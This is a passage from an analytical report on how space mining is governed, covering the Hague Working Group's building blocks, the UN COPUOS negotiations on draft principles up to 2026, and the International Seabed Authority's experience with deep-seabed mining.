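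Next, the home government declares a safety zone under Block 11. The zone must be necessary to ensure safety and avoid harmful interference with the mine, and it must not impede other operators' free access. Yet the government may restrict access "for a limited period of time" if it gives timely public notice of its reasons. The group did not explain how access can be both free and restricted, or how long a limited period may last. Lawyers dispute whether such restrictions are lawful. If two zones might overlap, the governments should consult each other.

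The zone and the priority right would serve different purposes and need not cover the same area. A scientific rover could cross the company's registered area, since it would not be seeking the ice, but it might have to wait outside the zone while a cargo ship landed. A rival miner might be able to pass through the zone but could not dig in the registered area.

The company can now extract ice and own it. Under Block 8, the framework would ensure that operators can lawfully acquire rights over extracted material through national laws or agreements between states. The company's title would therefore come from its home country's law rather than from the block itself, and that law would also determine when ownership begins. A buyer abroad would want its own government to accept that title. The framework should "enable" mutual recognition of such rights, a word that seems to leave each government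 free to refuse it.

While the mine operates, the home government must publish information about the mine's location and results, "taking into account" the operator's legitimate interests. A company could probably use this phrase to avoid revealing how much ice it had found. If the mine causes harm, or is likely to, the government must respond and consider changing or ending the project. When the company leaves, the government must report the condition of the site and any equipment left there.

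If a rival ignores the priority right and starts digging, the company may have little recourse. Block 19 only encourages the parties to settle disputes, for example through consultations or under the rules for space disputes that the Permanent Court of Arbitration issued in 2011. Those rules apply only when both sides agree to use them.

Finally, the home government has to share benefits by promoting other countries' participation in space resource activities, especially that of developing countries. Block 13 suggests training, access to information, joint ventures, exchanges of technology on mutually acceptable terms and an international fund. It also advises against "compulsory monetary benefit-sharing", so payments into the fund would be voluntary, though the framework would encourage the company to contribute. The government could train a few engineers from countries without a space programme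 and argue that it had done enough, because the blocks name no one who could overrule it.

### Changes from the 2017 draft

The Hague Space Resources Governance Working Group's *Draft Building Blocks for the Development of an International Framework* (2017) included the principle that mining "shall not harmfully interfere" with other ongoing space activities. The final text replaces this ban with a softer requirement, the duty to consult that states already have under the Outer Space Treaty. Under the draft, governments were also to take a "precautionary approach" to harm, which usually means acting before the danger is certain. Under the final text, they are to take "appropriate measures" to avoid and mitigate it.

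Other changes made the rules stricter. Governments must now act on harm they can reasonably expect, as well as harm that has occurred. They must also give advance notice of safety zones and consult when zones might overlap.

The draft provided for an "unrestricted search" for resources while letting an operator obtain a priority right to search a specific area. The group removed the contradiction by dropping the unrestricted search, a change that favours whoever registers first. Some commentators had asked how a priority right differs from an exclusive right, but the final text defines neither term. In practice the difference would have to be small, since a right to mine first is of little use if others may mine at the same time.

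The group added that companies could acquire ownership of resources through national legislation, which brought the text closer to the American and Luxembourg laws. The draft had called for the framework to "provide for" mutual recognition, but the group weakened this provision.

The block on benefit-sharing hardly changed after the draft appeared, although it had caused considerable debate beforehand. Hofmann recalled that this issue caused the most tension in the group. Participants from what she called quasi-planned economies wanted operators to pay part of their gains into an international fund, while those from liberal economies preferred voluntary contributions. The second group prevailed on the main point, since the block kept the fund as an option but did not require operators to pay into it.

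### The case for adaptive governance

The blocks leave so much open partly because the group believed in adaptive governance, the policy of adding rules step by step as technology and practice develop. In the introduction to the blocks, the group called it "neither necessary nor feasible" to deal with every aspect of space resources at once. It said states should regulate each activity at the appropriate time, based on the technology and practices of the day.

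In 1980, NASA's administrator, Robert Frosch, made much the same case against early rules. Engineers do not yet know, for example, how far dust from repeated landings in the crater will travel. If states fixed a safety distance now, it might be too short to protect a neighbour's solar panels, or so long that one mine could close the whole crater floor to others. States could start with notices and consultations, measure the dust from the first few missions, and set distances later.

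Reibaldi and Acierno (2020), who presented the blocks to COPUOS's scientific subcommittee, applied the idea to individual projects as well as to the framework. States would review the rules as circumstances changed, and a government could adjust or stop a mining project that proved harmful. *Developing a Global Order for Space Resources* (2021), an American law article, also favours rules that evolve in stages. It argues that comprehensive regimes overlook how much participants differ in goals, incentives and capabilities.

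The argument is persuasive for technical rules such as safety distances. It is less persuasive for the division of sites and benefits, where delay favours whoever is already mining. Nobody is responsible for deciding when the "appropriate time" has come, and the Moon Agreement has the same problem with the word "feasible". Block 20 calls for mechanisms to monitor and review the framework, perhaps based on reports from states, but sets no date for a review. In the 2017 draft, an international body would have been responsible for the framework's "modification or amendment" as well. The final text omits those words, so the group recommended an adaptive framework without saying who could change it.

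Priority rights could be part of the answer. Because they expire, states could set stricter conditions each time a site became available again, without taking anything away from the first operator. This would work with ten-year rights, but hardly with Sundahl's hundred-year ones. Radi would rather have states anticipate the problems of space mining and agree on clear rules before people are on the Moon, far from help and competing with each other.

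### Objections and replies

Radi describes priority rights as a "first come, first served" approach. This is a serious objection at the lunar poles, where the countries that can reach the ice soonest could register the best craters before others are able to get there. The group's main reply is to limit the rights in time and area. Radi thinks these limits introduce some proportionality between the pioneers' financial interests and everyone else's freedom to use space, though he considers it an open question whether states may limit that freedom at all.

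Hofmann replies that the ITU has long used a similar system of registration and coordination, and that it has proved pragmatic and effective. But after developing countries complained that early users would fill the best orbits, ITU members agreed in 1988 to reserve at least one orbital position for every country in certain frequency bands. The building blocks reserve nothing for latecomers. A framework could keep the registry and still set aside part of each good crater for them, and Block 7 is vague enough to allow this.

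Voluntary benefit-sharing is harder to defend, because the group set no time limit on its advice against compulsory payments, even for a mine that became very profitable. Supporters of the voluntary approach can argue that nobody yet knows whether space mining will make a profit, and that training and joint ventures would help a developing country more than a small share of profits that may never come. They can also point out that Block 13 would help all countries, whereas the Moon Agreement promises a share only to its parties. But these arguments justify only a delay in payments. The definitions narrow the duty further. Block 13 concerns benefits from the "utilization" of resources, a term that excludes marketing and distribution, so a government could argue that it need not share the proceeds from selling lunar water.

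Reibaldi said that about 120 people from 34 countries took part in the group, and the public consultation was open to everyone. The organisers extended the project beyond 2017 partly to increase its legitimacy by involving more stakeholders, but most participants could not vote. Leiden University's *The Hague International Space Resources Governance Working Group* explains that members decided whether to take observers' views into account, and that the group did not have to consider outside submissions. None of the consortium's partners came from China, Russia or India. Luxembourg, one of the funders, also had a stake in the outcome, and lists its work in the group alongside its own mining law among its efforts to clarify the legal framework (Luxembourg, 2022).

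The consensus of some 30 members is not evidence of what states would accept. The group could fairly answer that it claimed only to prepare a discussion, and that 110 delegations could never have produced such a concrete text in four years. That justifies the method, but a registry is of little use without the states that matter. Radi has the same doubt about priority rights as about safety zones. In the crater, a company from a country outside the agreement could lawfully ignore the registry and mine the registered ice.

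### Later use of the blocks

The first states signed the Artemis Accords eleven months after the group finished. The section on safety zones closely follows the work of the group's technical panel, but the Accords contain no registry or priority rights. Mike Gold, then at the space company Maxar, led the panel's team on safety zones and later helped lead the drafting of the Accords at NASA. The team concluded that conditions in space vary too much for a uniform system, and the Accords repeat its test for the size of a zone almost word for word.

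Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted the building blocks to the Legal Subcommittee of the UN's space committee, COPUOS, as a working paper in March 2020, a year before COPUOS set up its own working group on space resources. A later working paper from UN COPUOS (2022) cites this submission and describes space resources as "extractable and/or recoverable abiotic natural resources on celestial bodies". This wording is close to the Hague group's definition and differs mainly in referring to celestial bodies instead of outer space as a whole.

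*Relevant considerations for developing a set of initial recommended principles* (2023), by Australia, Austria and the Netherlands, compares the blocks with the Outer Space Treaty, the Moon Agreement and the Artemis Accords, theme by theme. The three governments, all parties to the Moon Agreement, listed the blocks and the Accords as non-binding. Under benefit-sharing, they found provisions in the Moon Agreement and the blocks, and entered "NIL" for the Outer Space Treaty and the Accords. A government that wants some commitment to share benefits but will not accept the common heritage of mankind principle can find wording for it in Block 13.

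Luxembourg and the Netherlands submitted all twenty blocks again on 12 November 2024, exactly five years after the group adopted them. The UN working group's chair and vice-chair had asked for contributions to a first draft of principles, and the two governments recommended considering the subject of every block for inclusion. The United Arab Emirates took up the term "priority rights" in its 2025 regulations, but only to choose among its own operators. No state or organisation has yet set up the international registry on which the Hague proposal depends.

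## The United Nations working group on space resource activities

Any member of COPUOS may take part in the United Nations working group on space resources, so China, Russia and India negotiate there on the same terms as the United States. This open membership gives the working group a standing that the Hague group never had. It is drafting non-binding principles and hopes to reach consensus on them by 2027, but any of the committee's 110 members can block the result.

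### The mandate and the work plan

Belgium and Greece asked for a working group in 2019. The Legal Subcommittee held informal consultations on the subject in 2021, and COPUOS agreed on the group's mandate later that year. Oosterveld and Campbell observed in *Space Resource Discussions in the UN Committee on the Peaceful Uses* (2021) that plans to extract lunar water and minerals were then developing faster than the law.

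UNOOSA's *Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* gives the group's full mandate. The group must collect information on space resource activities, study the existing law and assess whether a further framework, including new international instruments, would be useful. It must also develop "a set of initial recommended principles" for COPUOS to approve by consensus, after which the General Assembly may adopt them in a resolution. Finally, it must identify areas for further work, which may include rules on benefit-sharing.

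This mandate makes benefit-sharing a possible subject for later and does not require the principles to settle it. Governments that want to postpone the issue can therefore cite terms that every member accepted in 2021, while those that want to deal with it now can answer that the mandate does not exclude it from the principles.

In 2022 the group agreed on a five-year plan. It would gather submissions in 2023, hold an international conference in 2024 and exchange views on possible principles in 2025. The chair and vice-chair would prepare a draft in 2026, and the group would finish in 2027. Experts chosen by member states met in Luxembourg in March 2024 and in Vienna that April. Opinions at the two meetings varied widely, but Modern Diplomacy's *Space Resources 2024* (2024) described a "grand bargain" as within reach.

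The chair and vice-chair then invited contributions to a first draft. Eighteen governments, including China, Russia, Indonesia, Japan and Mexico, responded, as did six organisations with observer status. The Hague building blocks were also submitted as a contribution. The United States is not on UNOOSA's list of contributors, though it has argued for its position in the subcommittee.

### From the first draft to the September 2026 text

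Steven Freeland, an Australian law professor who was then vice-chair, circulated the first draft on 14 March 2025, a year earlier than planned. The official version, COPUOS's *Initial draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities* (2025), followed on 27 March. At the subcommittee's session that May, Freeland became chair and Ayman Mahmoud Mohamed Ahmed of Egypt became vice-chair, while delegations worked through the headings and preamble.

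Their edits went into the July 2025 version. *Updated draft set of recommended principles for space resource activities*, by Freeland and Ahmed, has two parts. Part 1 contains principles on which the group seemed to have a common understanding "in general terms", and Part 2 contains possible additions on which it did not. Both parts contain many disputed words, marked with square brackets.

Further versions followed in October and December 2025. The October version still listed the clause on whether extraction counts as appropriation among those on which there was no common understanding, according to Space Renaissance International's *Input to the Working Group on Legal Aspects of Space Resource Activities* (2025). At its April 2026 session, the group agreed to work through the preamble, the definitions and the principles in order, and several more drafts came out during the session and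 just after it. Austria's delegate complained of "many brackets, many options" and urged the chairs to update the text boldly by the end of the session.

The consolidated draft followed in September 2026. Ünüvar (2026) reports in *Space Resources and the Anatomy of Consensus at COPUOS* that the draft selects, combines or removes earlier alternatives, and treats it as a guide to the wording on which states are starting to agree. Ünüvar teaches law at Exeter and advises the Moon Village Association, an observer at COPUOS. Member states can still change any part of the draft.

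The July 2025 draft includes rival wordings side by side, which makes clear what governments disagreed about at the time. The text they may approve in 2027 will differ from it.

### What most governments accept

Much of Part 1 repeats the Outer Space Treaty. Space resource activities are to comply with international law, serve peaceful purposes, leave every area of celestial bodies open to all and avoid national appropriation. States remain responsible for their companies and must authorise and supervise them.

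A few provisions in the July text go further. Under Principle 8, a state that received a request for consultations would have to consult in good faith, which the treaty does not expressly require. Due regard would extend to the interests of states that cannot yet mine but may want to later. Governments would review a company's plans comprehensively before authorising them, and give priority to scientific missions that promote the interests of all humankind.

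Principle 5 would have states restore mined areas to their original condition "to the greatest extent practicable". A company could level its pits and remove its machines, but it could not replace the ice it had extracted. No mine could meet a strict duty of restoration, so what the principle requires depends on what counts as "practicable".

The agreement also covers less than the two-part layout suggests. It concerns only the general ideas in the headings, and some of the headings were still in dispute. The heading of Principle 6 offered a choice between the "prioritization", "freedom" and "involvement" of scientific research. Only "prioritization" would give scientific uses, such as a telescope, precedence over mining.

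Environmental impact assessment was also unsettled. The July text included it in brackets as part of the authorisation process. The Netherlands wants the principles to provide for assessments. Britain, which already has them in domestic law, asked for more detail before supporting the idea. Italy warned against detailed or burdensome requirements while there was so little technical consensus and practical experience.

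### What the governments want

The United States based its position in April 2026 on the needs of its lunar programme. According to the United Nations' transcript, its delegate argued that a lasting presence on the Moon will need local materials, because bringing everything from Earth is impractical. Developing the technology takes a lot of public and private money, and some of the projects will fail. The United States therefore doesn't want rules that might discourage the first missions. It holds that companies may own the resources they have removed, and that the four space treaties it has joined already protect other states' interests during those missions. It would accept a short set of high-level, non-binding principles that starts from the Artemis Accords and takes account of companies' advice on what is feasible.

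Canada set out the legal argument more fully. Article I of the Outer Space Treaty makes the use of space "the province of all mankind", which Canada takes to mean that everyone may use space, including its resources. The common heritage of mankind is a different concept, which takes its meaning from the Moon Agreement and does not apply to most states. Canada also rejected the charge that national mining laws are unilateral, because Article VI requires a state to authorise and supervise its companies. That is a good defence of licensing laws but a weaker defence of the clauses on ownership, because a duty to supervise a company does not establish what rights the government may give it.

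Other signatories of the Accords want more than the United States does. Germany called outer space a global commons, a term President Trump rejected in a 2020 order, and asked for principles that do more than restate existing law. Brazil considers the existing framework insufficient. Its new space law provides for resource activities, but Brazil does not intend to write detailed rules until there is a broad international understanding. The Netherlands wants the group to develop priority rights, registration and dispute settlement to give operators legal certainty. The 78 signatories of the Accords therefore cannot all be counted as supporters of the American position in Vienna.

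Russia objected to attempts to legalise the appropriation of extracted resources through national law, and to the creation of special zones on celestial bodies. It argued that states that have written their own interpretations into legislation will later find it difficult, or even impossible, to agree on common rules. That is a fair concern, and Brazil and Panama also warned of fragmentation.

Russia also wants definitions first, and very broad ones. In April 2026 it counted celestial bodies themselves, orbits, radio frequencies and energy as resources. Azerbaijan's space agency had taken a similar view in its *Submission on the Mandate and Purpose of the Working Group*, which proposed including anything beyond the Earth that might have economic value. The July draft had bracketed words that would exclude orbits, the radio spectrum and solar energy. Russia treats space resources as an integral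 part of outer space, so in its view every rule for outer space applies to them too. If that is right, the ban on appropriating outer space would presumably cover the ice in a crater as well as the crater itself. But a definition this broad would slow the work down, because the ITU already coordinates orbits and frequencies.

China was more accommodating. It found the text increasingly balanced and had submitted new wording on how to reconcile the freedom to use resources with non-appropriation. It asked the group to refine the principles on benefit-sharing, encourage science and explore an "operational registration system", so that activities on the Moon would be orderly. It wanted the principles to allow for countries' future plans but address urgent, practical problems. Its own statement did not attack national mining laws. A country that plans to mine has reason to want a register, which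 could protect Chinese sites as well as American ones.

China endorsed a more critical statement from the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries. India, also a signatory of the Accords, delivered it. The group was concerned that some countries had passed laws allowing the exploitation of celestial bodies for profit, and it wanted the subcommittee to examine how these laws fit with the treaties. It insisted on equitable access and a share of the benefits for developing countries, and it was open to an international instrument on commercial activities.

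Individual members gave further reasons. Colombia feared that the most capable operators would in practice appropriate resources, however the law classified this. South Africa argued that it was not the group's task to validate national approaches, since national laws and bilateral arrangements cannot settle questions that remain contested among all states. Iran pointed out that only a few countries can extract space resources, and wanted a comprehensive, legally binding framework eventually. Malaysia preferred to develop the rules gradually as technology advances.

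The Group of 77 called outer space the "common province of humankind" and did not invoke the common heritage, the phrase that developing countries fought for in the 1970s. The bloc now relies on language that the United States accepted in 1967, which makes it easier to agree on a preamble but does not settle what the language means. In May 2025, however, one delegation still described space resources as the common heritage of humankind, and another thought that the Moon Agreement could provide a flexible basis for rules, even for states outside it. COPUOS did not name either delegation in its official report.

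### Whether extraction is appropriation

The most contentious addition in Part 2 is the statement that extraction "does not inherently constitute national appropriation". It follows the Artemis Accords almost word for word and rests on the same legal argument.

The brackets show how far apart the delegations were. One pair encloses an opening phrase that would make the sentence subject to the principles on international law and non-appropriation. The phrase would let a government that objected to a particular mine cite those principles against it. Without it, the sentence would look more like a general permission. The legal difference is small, since "inherently" already leaves room for objections, but the political difference is larger, because a minister could quote the shorter sentence at home as proof that the UN had approved mining. Another pair encloses wording that would extend the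 sentence from extraction to "utilization", which could cover using up the ice as well as digging it out.

Neither version mentions ownership. A state could accept that digging up ice does not appropriate the Moon and still deny that American or Japanese law can make the ice a company's property. Ownership appears only near the end of Part 2, in brackets, in a long list of subjects that states might take up in a later review. So even if states agreed on the disputed sentence, an investor would get less from it than the American law already grants.

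### Safety zones

Under another addition, a state could "establish [declare] a temporary safety [coordination] zone" around its operation when this was necessary for safety and to avoid harmful interference. "Declare" suggests announcing where work is going on, while "establish" suggests creating something that others must respect. "Safety zone" sounds more like a place to keep out of than "coordination zone", where neighbours would expect to talk to the operator. Further bracketed text would require sufficient notice to all other states beforehand.

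Chile took the most constructive of the critical positions in April 2026. It accepted that such zones might be technically justified but saw a risk that they would exclude others in practice, and it suggested borrowing limits from other areas of law to keep them temporary and non-exclusive. Italy, which supports the Accords, also wanted to work out the practical details so that zones remained consistent with free access.

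The July draft lists the size, duration and other criteria of a zone as subjects for a future review. Leaving limits until later seems a mistake, because governments such as Chile's object mainly to zones without limits. A maximum size, even a provisional one, might make it easier for them to accept zones.

### Notice and consultation before work begins

In the version with a common understanding, states would inform the UN, the public and scientists about their activities in a timely manner "when conducting" them. The disputed addition would require states to do so before they start and to explain what they had done to prevent interference. Early notice would help others planning to land on the same crowded ridge, because a landing site is much easier to change before landing than after. But it could also reveal to a company's competitors where the company expects to find the best ice.

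Both versions contain the phrase "to the greatest extent feasible and practicable" in brackets. The phrase comes from Article XI of the Outer Space Treaty, where it lets a government decide how much to reveal. If the group deleted it, the principle would call for more disclosure than the treaty does.

Prior consultation also divided the group, which is surprising because Article IX already requires it when a state expects to cause harmful interference. The proposed version is slightly wider. It would apply when other states "may suffer" such interference, and it would cover all states, not only parties to the treaty. These small differences were enough to put a long-standing duty into Part 2. Governments evidently see a risk in restating the treaty, since any change of wording could later be used to argue about what the treaty means.

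### Using up a site or destroying a body

Part 2 also includes a clause under which states would avoid depleting a site's resources or destroying the celestial body that contains them. Some states share the general concern. Austria warned in April 2026 against repeating in space the unsustainable and unequal use of the Earth's resources, and France asked that extraction be reasonable and take account of future generations.

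The depletion clause is very strict. Every mine depletes its deposit, so an operator would have to stop while some of the ice was still in the ground, and the text does not specify how much must remain. Nobody could mine all of a ten-metre asteroid. This restriction makes sense for the Moon's few good polar craters, but much less for small asteroids. The list of subjects for later review includes different rules for different types of bodies, and the clause would be easier to defend if it made that distinction.

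### Benefit-sharing

Part 1 contains the general principle that space resource activities should benefit all humankind. The July draft left the ways of achieving this for later review: rules on equitable sharing, technology transfer to developing countries, and the distribution of part of the extracted material to states and scientists. One member, unnamed in the draft, proposed a separate principle under which states would promote training, technology transfer and joint ventures now, and explore UN mechanisms for sharing benefits equitably.

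The United States calls it "counterproductive" to discuss sharing the benefits of resources that nobody has yet extracted on a large scale. Britain insists that technology transfer be voluntary and on mutually agreed terms. The American objection is reasonable against a formula for dividing profits, since there are no profits to divide. It has much less force against what some developing countries asked for in April 2026, because a government can train engineers and publish survey data before any mine makes money. South Africa wanted meaningful capacity-building and scientific cooperation, and Brazil wanted data-sharing to narrow the information gap between countries.

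Payments are harder, because the July draft provides only that states "may" review the principles as activities develop. That postpones the question without setting a date to return to it. Britain wants a review mechanism so that the group need not write speculative rules now, for example on selling space resources on Earth. A fixed date for the first review would serve that purpose and also give developing countries some assurance that states will return to the question of payments.

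### An international body

The most ambitious proposal in the July draft is that states consider creating a special international body to ensure compliance with space resource law. The draft does not name the sponsor, but the idea fits Russia's position. In 2024 Russia described a mechanism to control the exploration and use of space resources as an important task for the group, and in 2026 it again called for monitoring.

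Part 2 also lists licensing, monitoring, registration and dispute settlement together, but only as functions of a mechanism that states might discuss in a later review. Greece suggested in April 2026 that the group take inspiration from the International Seabed Authority, the ITU and the regime for Antarctica, according to the United Nations. The Maldives recommended the recent agreement on biodiversity in the high seas as a model for talks on lunar activities, because it had shown that states could still negotiate an instrument for a global commons. Türkiye objected that the law of the sea is a different system and that references to it do not belong in the committee's documents.

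A licensing authority has almost no chance of being created by 2027, since the United States sees no need for further binding agreements on the fundamental issues. A register is more plausible. China wants to explore one, and the Netherlands, an American partner, wants comprehensive registration of resource activities. The two countries may have different systems in mind, but a register is one of the few ideas in the talks with supporters among both the Accords countries and those in the Chinese-Russian lunar programme.

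### "Shall" or "should"

The last line of the July preamble says that states "shall" or "should" be guided by the principles, with both words in brackets. The principles themselves use "shall" much more often than "should".

Britain wants the principles to use "should" throughout, because "shall" normally expresses a legal duty and the principles will not create any. With Australia and Canada, it also proposed a statement in the preamble that the principles create no binding rights or obligations and are not intended to affect existing ones. Austria welcomed Principle 1 as drafted, under which activities "shall" comply with international law.

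Neither "should" nor "shall" suits the whole text. "Should" makes a binding obligation sound optional where a principle repeats a treaty rule, such as the ban on appropriation, while "shall" makes a recommendation sound like a duty where a principle goes beyond the treaty, as with restoring a site. The group could use each word where it fits, but it would then have to agree, clause by clause, on what the treaty already requires, and delegations disagree about that. The British statement in the preamble would remove most of the legal risk whichever word the group chose, and it may be easier to agree on than dozens of separate verbs.

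### Too little money and six more meetings

The negotiations coincide with a cash shortage at the United Nations, which Martinez attributes mainly to member states that pay their contributions late or not at all. The UN cut the committee's June 2026 session from eight days to seven and limited most statements to three minutes. With less time for interpretation, much of the substantive work moved into informal talks held only in English. Some documents were not ready until the last afternoon, so delegations that work in other languages had little time to read the draft report.

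The working group also relies heavily on informal meetings. Around the April 2026 session it held four formal meetings and seven informal ones. The Group of 77 wants these discussions held in formal sessions, with enough time and with interpretation into all six official languages. Interpretation matters because a dispute can depend on the difference between "establish" and "declare", and a delegate who follows the talks in a second language can easily miss what a change of verb concedes. The Maldives added that shorter sessions are hardest on small delegations.

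The shortage also affects how the UN could use the principles once it had them. *UNCOPUOS Legal Subcommittee 2025 Updates* (Jardine, 2025) reported that UNOOSA had limited itself to core events such as COPUOS sessions and had reduced staff travel. A planned repository for the information that states submit under Article XI still had no budget in April 2026. If governments began to give notice of every mining project, UNOOSA would need money and staff to handle the notices.

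The group can hold up to six more meetings before the Legal Subcommittee meets in April 2027, according to the chair's report in the United Nations' transcript. The first took place on 24 September 2026. The UN was to translate the consolidated draft into all official languages, which should help delegations disadvantaged by the English-only talks. COPUOS also needs an agreed agenda for 2027, which Italy was to seek at the General Assembly in October 2026.

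Even after the working group reached consensus, a single government could hold up the text in the subcommittee or the full committee. The easiest way to meet the deadline would be to leave out most of the disputed additions and put them on the list for later review. The United States would then largely get the short, high-level text it prefers, even if its arguments persuaded nobody.

### What adoption would change

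If the General Assembly adopted the principles, states and companies would have no new legal obligations. Where a principle repeats a rule in the Outer Space Treaty, states would still have to comply with that rule.

The principles' main practical effect would be on national law. Brazil is waiting for an international understanding before it writes detailed rules, and Saudi Arabia has drafted regulations that cover space resources. Both could use the principles as a common checklist for licences. Canada has suggested that the group might next work on guidance for national legislation. Hasan Abbas told the Open Lunar Foundation that principles from COPUOS can develop into guidelines and best practices and then shape national rules, which gradually leaves less room for rival interpretations. It is uncertain how well states and companies would follow such rules.

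Adoption could also affect the dispute over Article II. If all 110 members accepted the sentence on extraction, governments that favour mining would cite it as evidence that the parties now agree on what the treaty means. This probably explains why delegations fight so hard over a sentence in a non-binding text. The preamble that Britain, Australia and Canada want would protect them against new duties, but it would also weaken their own case on ownership, because principles that are not intended to affect existing rights are poor evidence that those rights have been clarified. If the group dropped the sentence, the legal position would not change, since silence in the principles would not make extraction unlawful.

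*Space Resource Activities in the UN*, by the Moscow scholars Vylegzhanin and Muntian (2025), describes the draft as a compromise that could win broad support without removing the fundamental disagreements. This assessment is fair, but it would also apply to almost any text that both the United States and Russia could accept.

If their governments followed the principles, adoption would still be some help to two companies that want ice from the same crater. Each government would review its company's plans, publish where and how the company was working, and consult in good faith if the other government asked. Both companies would know much more about each other than the Outer Space Treaty guarantees today. But the July 2025 wording provides no register to settle who came first, no limit on how much either company could take, and no agreed share for anyone else.

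## How a common-heritage regime has worked on the deep seabed

Greece suggested that the working group learn from the International Seabed Authority, the only body through which states have applied the common heritage of mankind to minerals. The Authority, based in Jamaica, controls mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction, known in law as the Area. Companies mainly want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps of nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese that lie on the sediment several kilometres down. The Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico, may hold more cobalt, manganese and nickel than all known deposits on land, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Interest in Seabed Mining in Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2026).

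### The terms of 1982

Under the Law of the Sea Convention of 1982, no state may claim any of the Area, the seabed beyond national jurisdiction, and states must share the economic benefits of mining it equitably. The Convention also set up in detail the kind of institutions that the Moon Agreement left for later. Every party belongs to the International Seabed Authority, and nobody from a party state may mine the Area without a contract from the Authority.

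The Authority was to have its own mining company, the Enterprise. A firm that wanted a contract had to propose an area large enough for two mines of equal estimated value. The Authority would give the firm one half and reserve the other for the Enterprise or for developing countries. Member states were to lend or guarantee the money for the Enterprise's first mine. The firm also had to sell its technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if the Enterprise could not buy something equally good on the open market.

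To protect countries that mined the same metals on land, the Convention capped total seabed production for about 25 years, under a formula based on growth in world demand for nickel. A contractor owed $1 million a year before it mined anything. Once it began production, it owed either a charge on production or a combination of that charge and a share of its profits.

The United States voted against the Convention in April 1982, and no major industrial state ratified it in the next eleven years. These governments saw the Enterprise as a competitor that their taxpayers would have to finance and their companies would have to equip. They also objected to a production cap that would keep metal prices up for importing countries.

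Their strongest objection was to how the mining rules could be changed. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, a conference was to review the whole system. If it could not reach agreement within five years, three-quarters of the parties could amend the rules for everyone, including states that had voted against the change. The Moon Agreement has no such provision, so a government that feared being outvoted had much more reason to refuse the seabed treaty than the Moon Agreement.

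### What changed in 1994

By November 1993 sixty states, almost all of them developing countries, had ratified the Convention, enough to bring it into force a year later. Developing and industrial states both had reason to settle. The Authority was about to open without the members that had the money and the mining technology. The industrial states were about to lose their chance to shape it from within, and they also wanted the rest of the Convention, including its rules on navigation.

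The July 1994 implementing agreement kept the common-heritage principle, the Authority and the reserved sites, but removed most of the terms the industrial states had rejected. It ended the production cap, the $1 million annual fee and the duty to sell technology. States no longer had to finance the Enterprise, which would have to start with joint ventures and follow the same rules as other miners. The review conference lost its power to impose amendments.

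The agreement also changed how the Authority makes decisions. Its Council has 36 members, elected in groups that represent interests such as major consumers of the metals, major investors in seabed mining, and exporters. If consensus fails, a two-thirds majority can decide most questions, but a majority within any one of the main groups can block the decision. The major consumers have four seats, so three of them can block a decision. The agreement entitles the United States, as the largest economy in 1994, to one of those seats if it joins. When the Authority's Assembly elected Italy to the Council in July 2026, it recorded that Italy would give up its seat if the United States became a member, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

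These changes brought in every large industrial state except the United States. The 2026 annual report of the International Seabed Authority (2026) lists 172 members: 171 states and the European Union. Of these, 155 have also joined the 1994 agreement, and the other 17 take part under arrangements based on it. President Clinton signed the agreement and sent it to the Senate with the Convention, but the full Senate has never voted on either.

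The settlement shows that mining powers can accept a treaty based on "common heritage" if they can block decisions and do not have to subsidise a competitor. But supporters of the Moon Agreement who want to repair it in the same way lack the leverage that supporters of the seabed regime had in 1993, because no lunar authority is about to open without the spacefaring states.

### Thirty-one contracts and no mine

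The Authority has been most successful at allocating sites. It has 31 exploration contracts in force, 17 of them in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone. Each gives the holder an exclusive right to explore an area for a type of mineral. The holders include companies and state agencies from China, Russia, Japan, South Korea, France and Germany. These rivals have worked in the same part of the Pacific without a serious dispute over boundaries.

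Contractors also have to return parts of their areas. In July 2026 the Council noted that South Korea had returned a third of one of its areas and that a German federal institute had returned three-quarters of another area. The Hague building blocks contain no such rule to prevent the hoarding of sites.

The Authority has been much slower to write rules for mining itself. It adopted its first exploration rules in 2000 and began work on mining rules in 2013 (Brekke 2018, *ISA Draft Regulations for Exploitation*). Exploration contracts last 15 years, after which the holders are supposed to start mining. By 2018 the first seven had expired and the Authority had extended them for five years. In March 2026 the Council approved six more five-year extensions.

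The 1994 agreement has a provision to prevent this kind of delay. If a state whose company intends to apply for a mining contract asks for rules, the Council must complete them within two years. If it misses that deadline, it must still consider the application. The Pacific island state of Nauru used this provision in June 2021 on behalf of a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm. The Council missed the deadline in 2023, but no company has applied to the Authority for a mining contract.

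The seabed treaties expressly provide for an application before the rules are ready, but many states dispute whether the Council could approve a mine without rules (Bombaka and Tippet, *Equity, Benefit-Sharing and Financial Architecture in the International Seabed Area*, 2026). Members have consistently maintained that mining must not begin before they adopt the rules (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, March 2026), and in practice they have imposed a wait. A company from a state that is party to the Moon Agreement might face similar pressure to wait.

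The International Seabed Authority's current *Draft regulations on exploitation of Mineral resources in the Area* (2026) runs to 335 pages. Secretary-General Leticia Carvalho wanted the rules finished by the end of 2026, but the Authority's Council ended its July session without agreeing on many of them, including those on royalties, environmental costs and the rights of coastal states. Forty-six countries now want a moratorium or precautionary pause on mining, mainly because scientists know so little about life on the deep seabed.

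Commercial production has not begun, so there have been no royalties to share. The Authority's budget for 2025 and 2026 was $26.4 million. Most of this came from its members, and about 18 per cent of revenue was expected to come from contractors' fees. The Enterprise has an interim director but does not yet operate independently. Developing countries have received training places and access to research, much as the Hague group proposed for space.

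The slow rule-making has probably discouraged investment. Many contractors spend much less than they had planned, and they told the Authority's technical commission that the lack of mining rules was the reason. Leigh Ratiner had predicted this when he opposed the Moon Agreement. But American companies had an alternative, because Congress passed its own seabed mining law in 1980. The government issued four exploration licences under that law in 1984, two of which companies gave up in the late 1990s, but it has never issued a permit for commercial mining.

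National licensing produced no mine either. It is an imperfect comparison with the international system, because an American licence gave no protection against foreign rivals. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which issues the licences, acknowledged in 2017 that a company's domestic rights "are not secured internationally". Still, the absence of a mine under either system after four decades suggests that cost and technology mattered at least as much as the common-heritage principle.

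### The American decision to license alone

In March 2025, just before the Council finished a session in Jamaica, members learned that the American subsidiary of The Metals Company planned to seek permission to mine under the 1980 law. On 24 April President Trump told NOAA in an executive order to speed up licences and permits for the international seabed. In January 2026 NOAA changed its rules so that a company could apply for an exploration licence and a mining permit at the same time.

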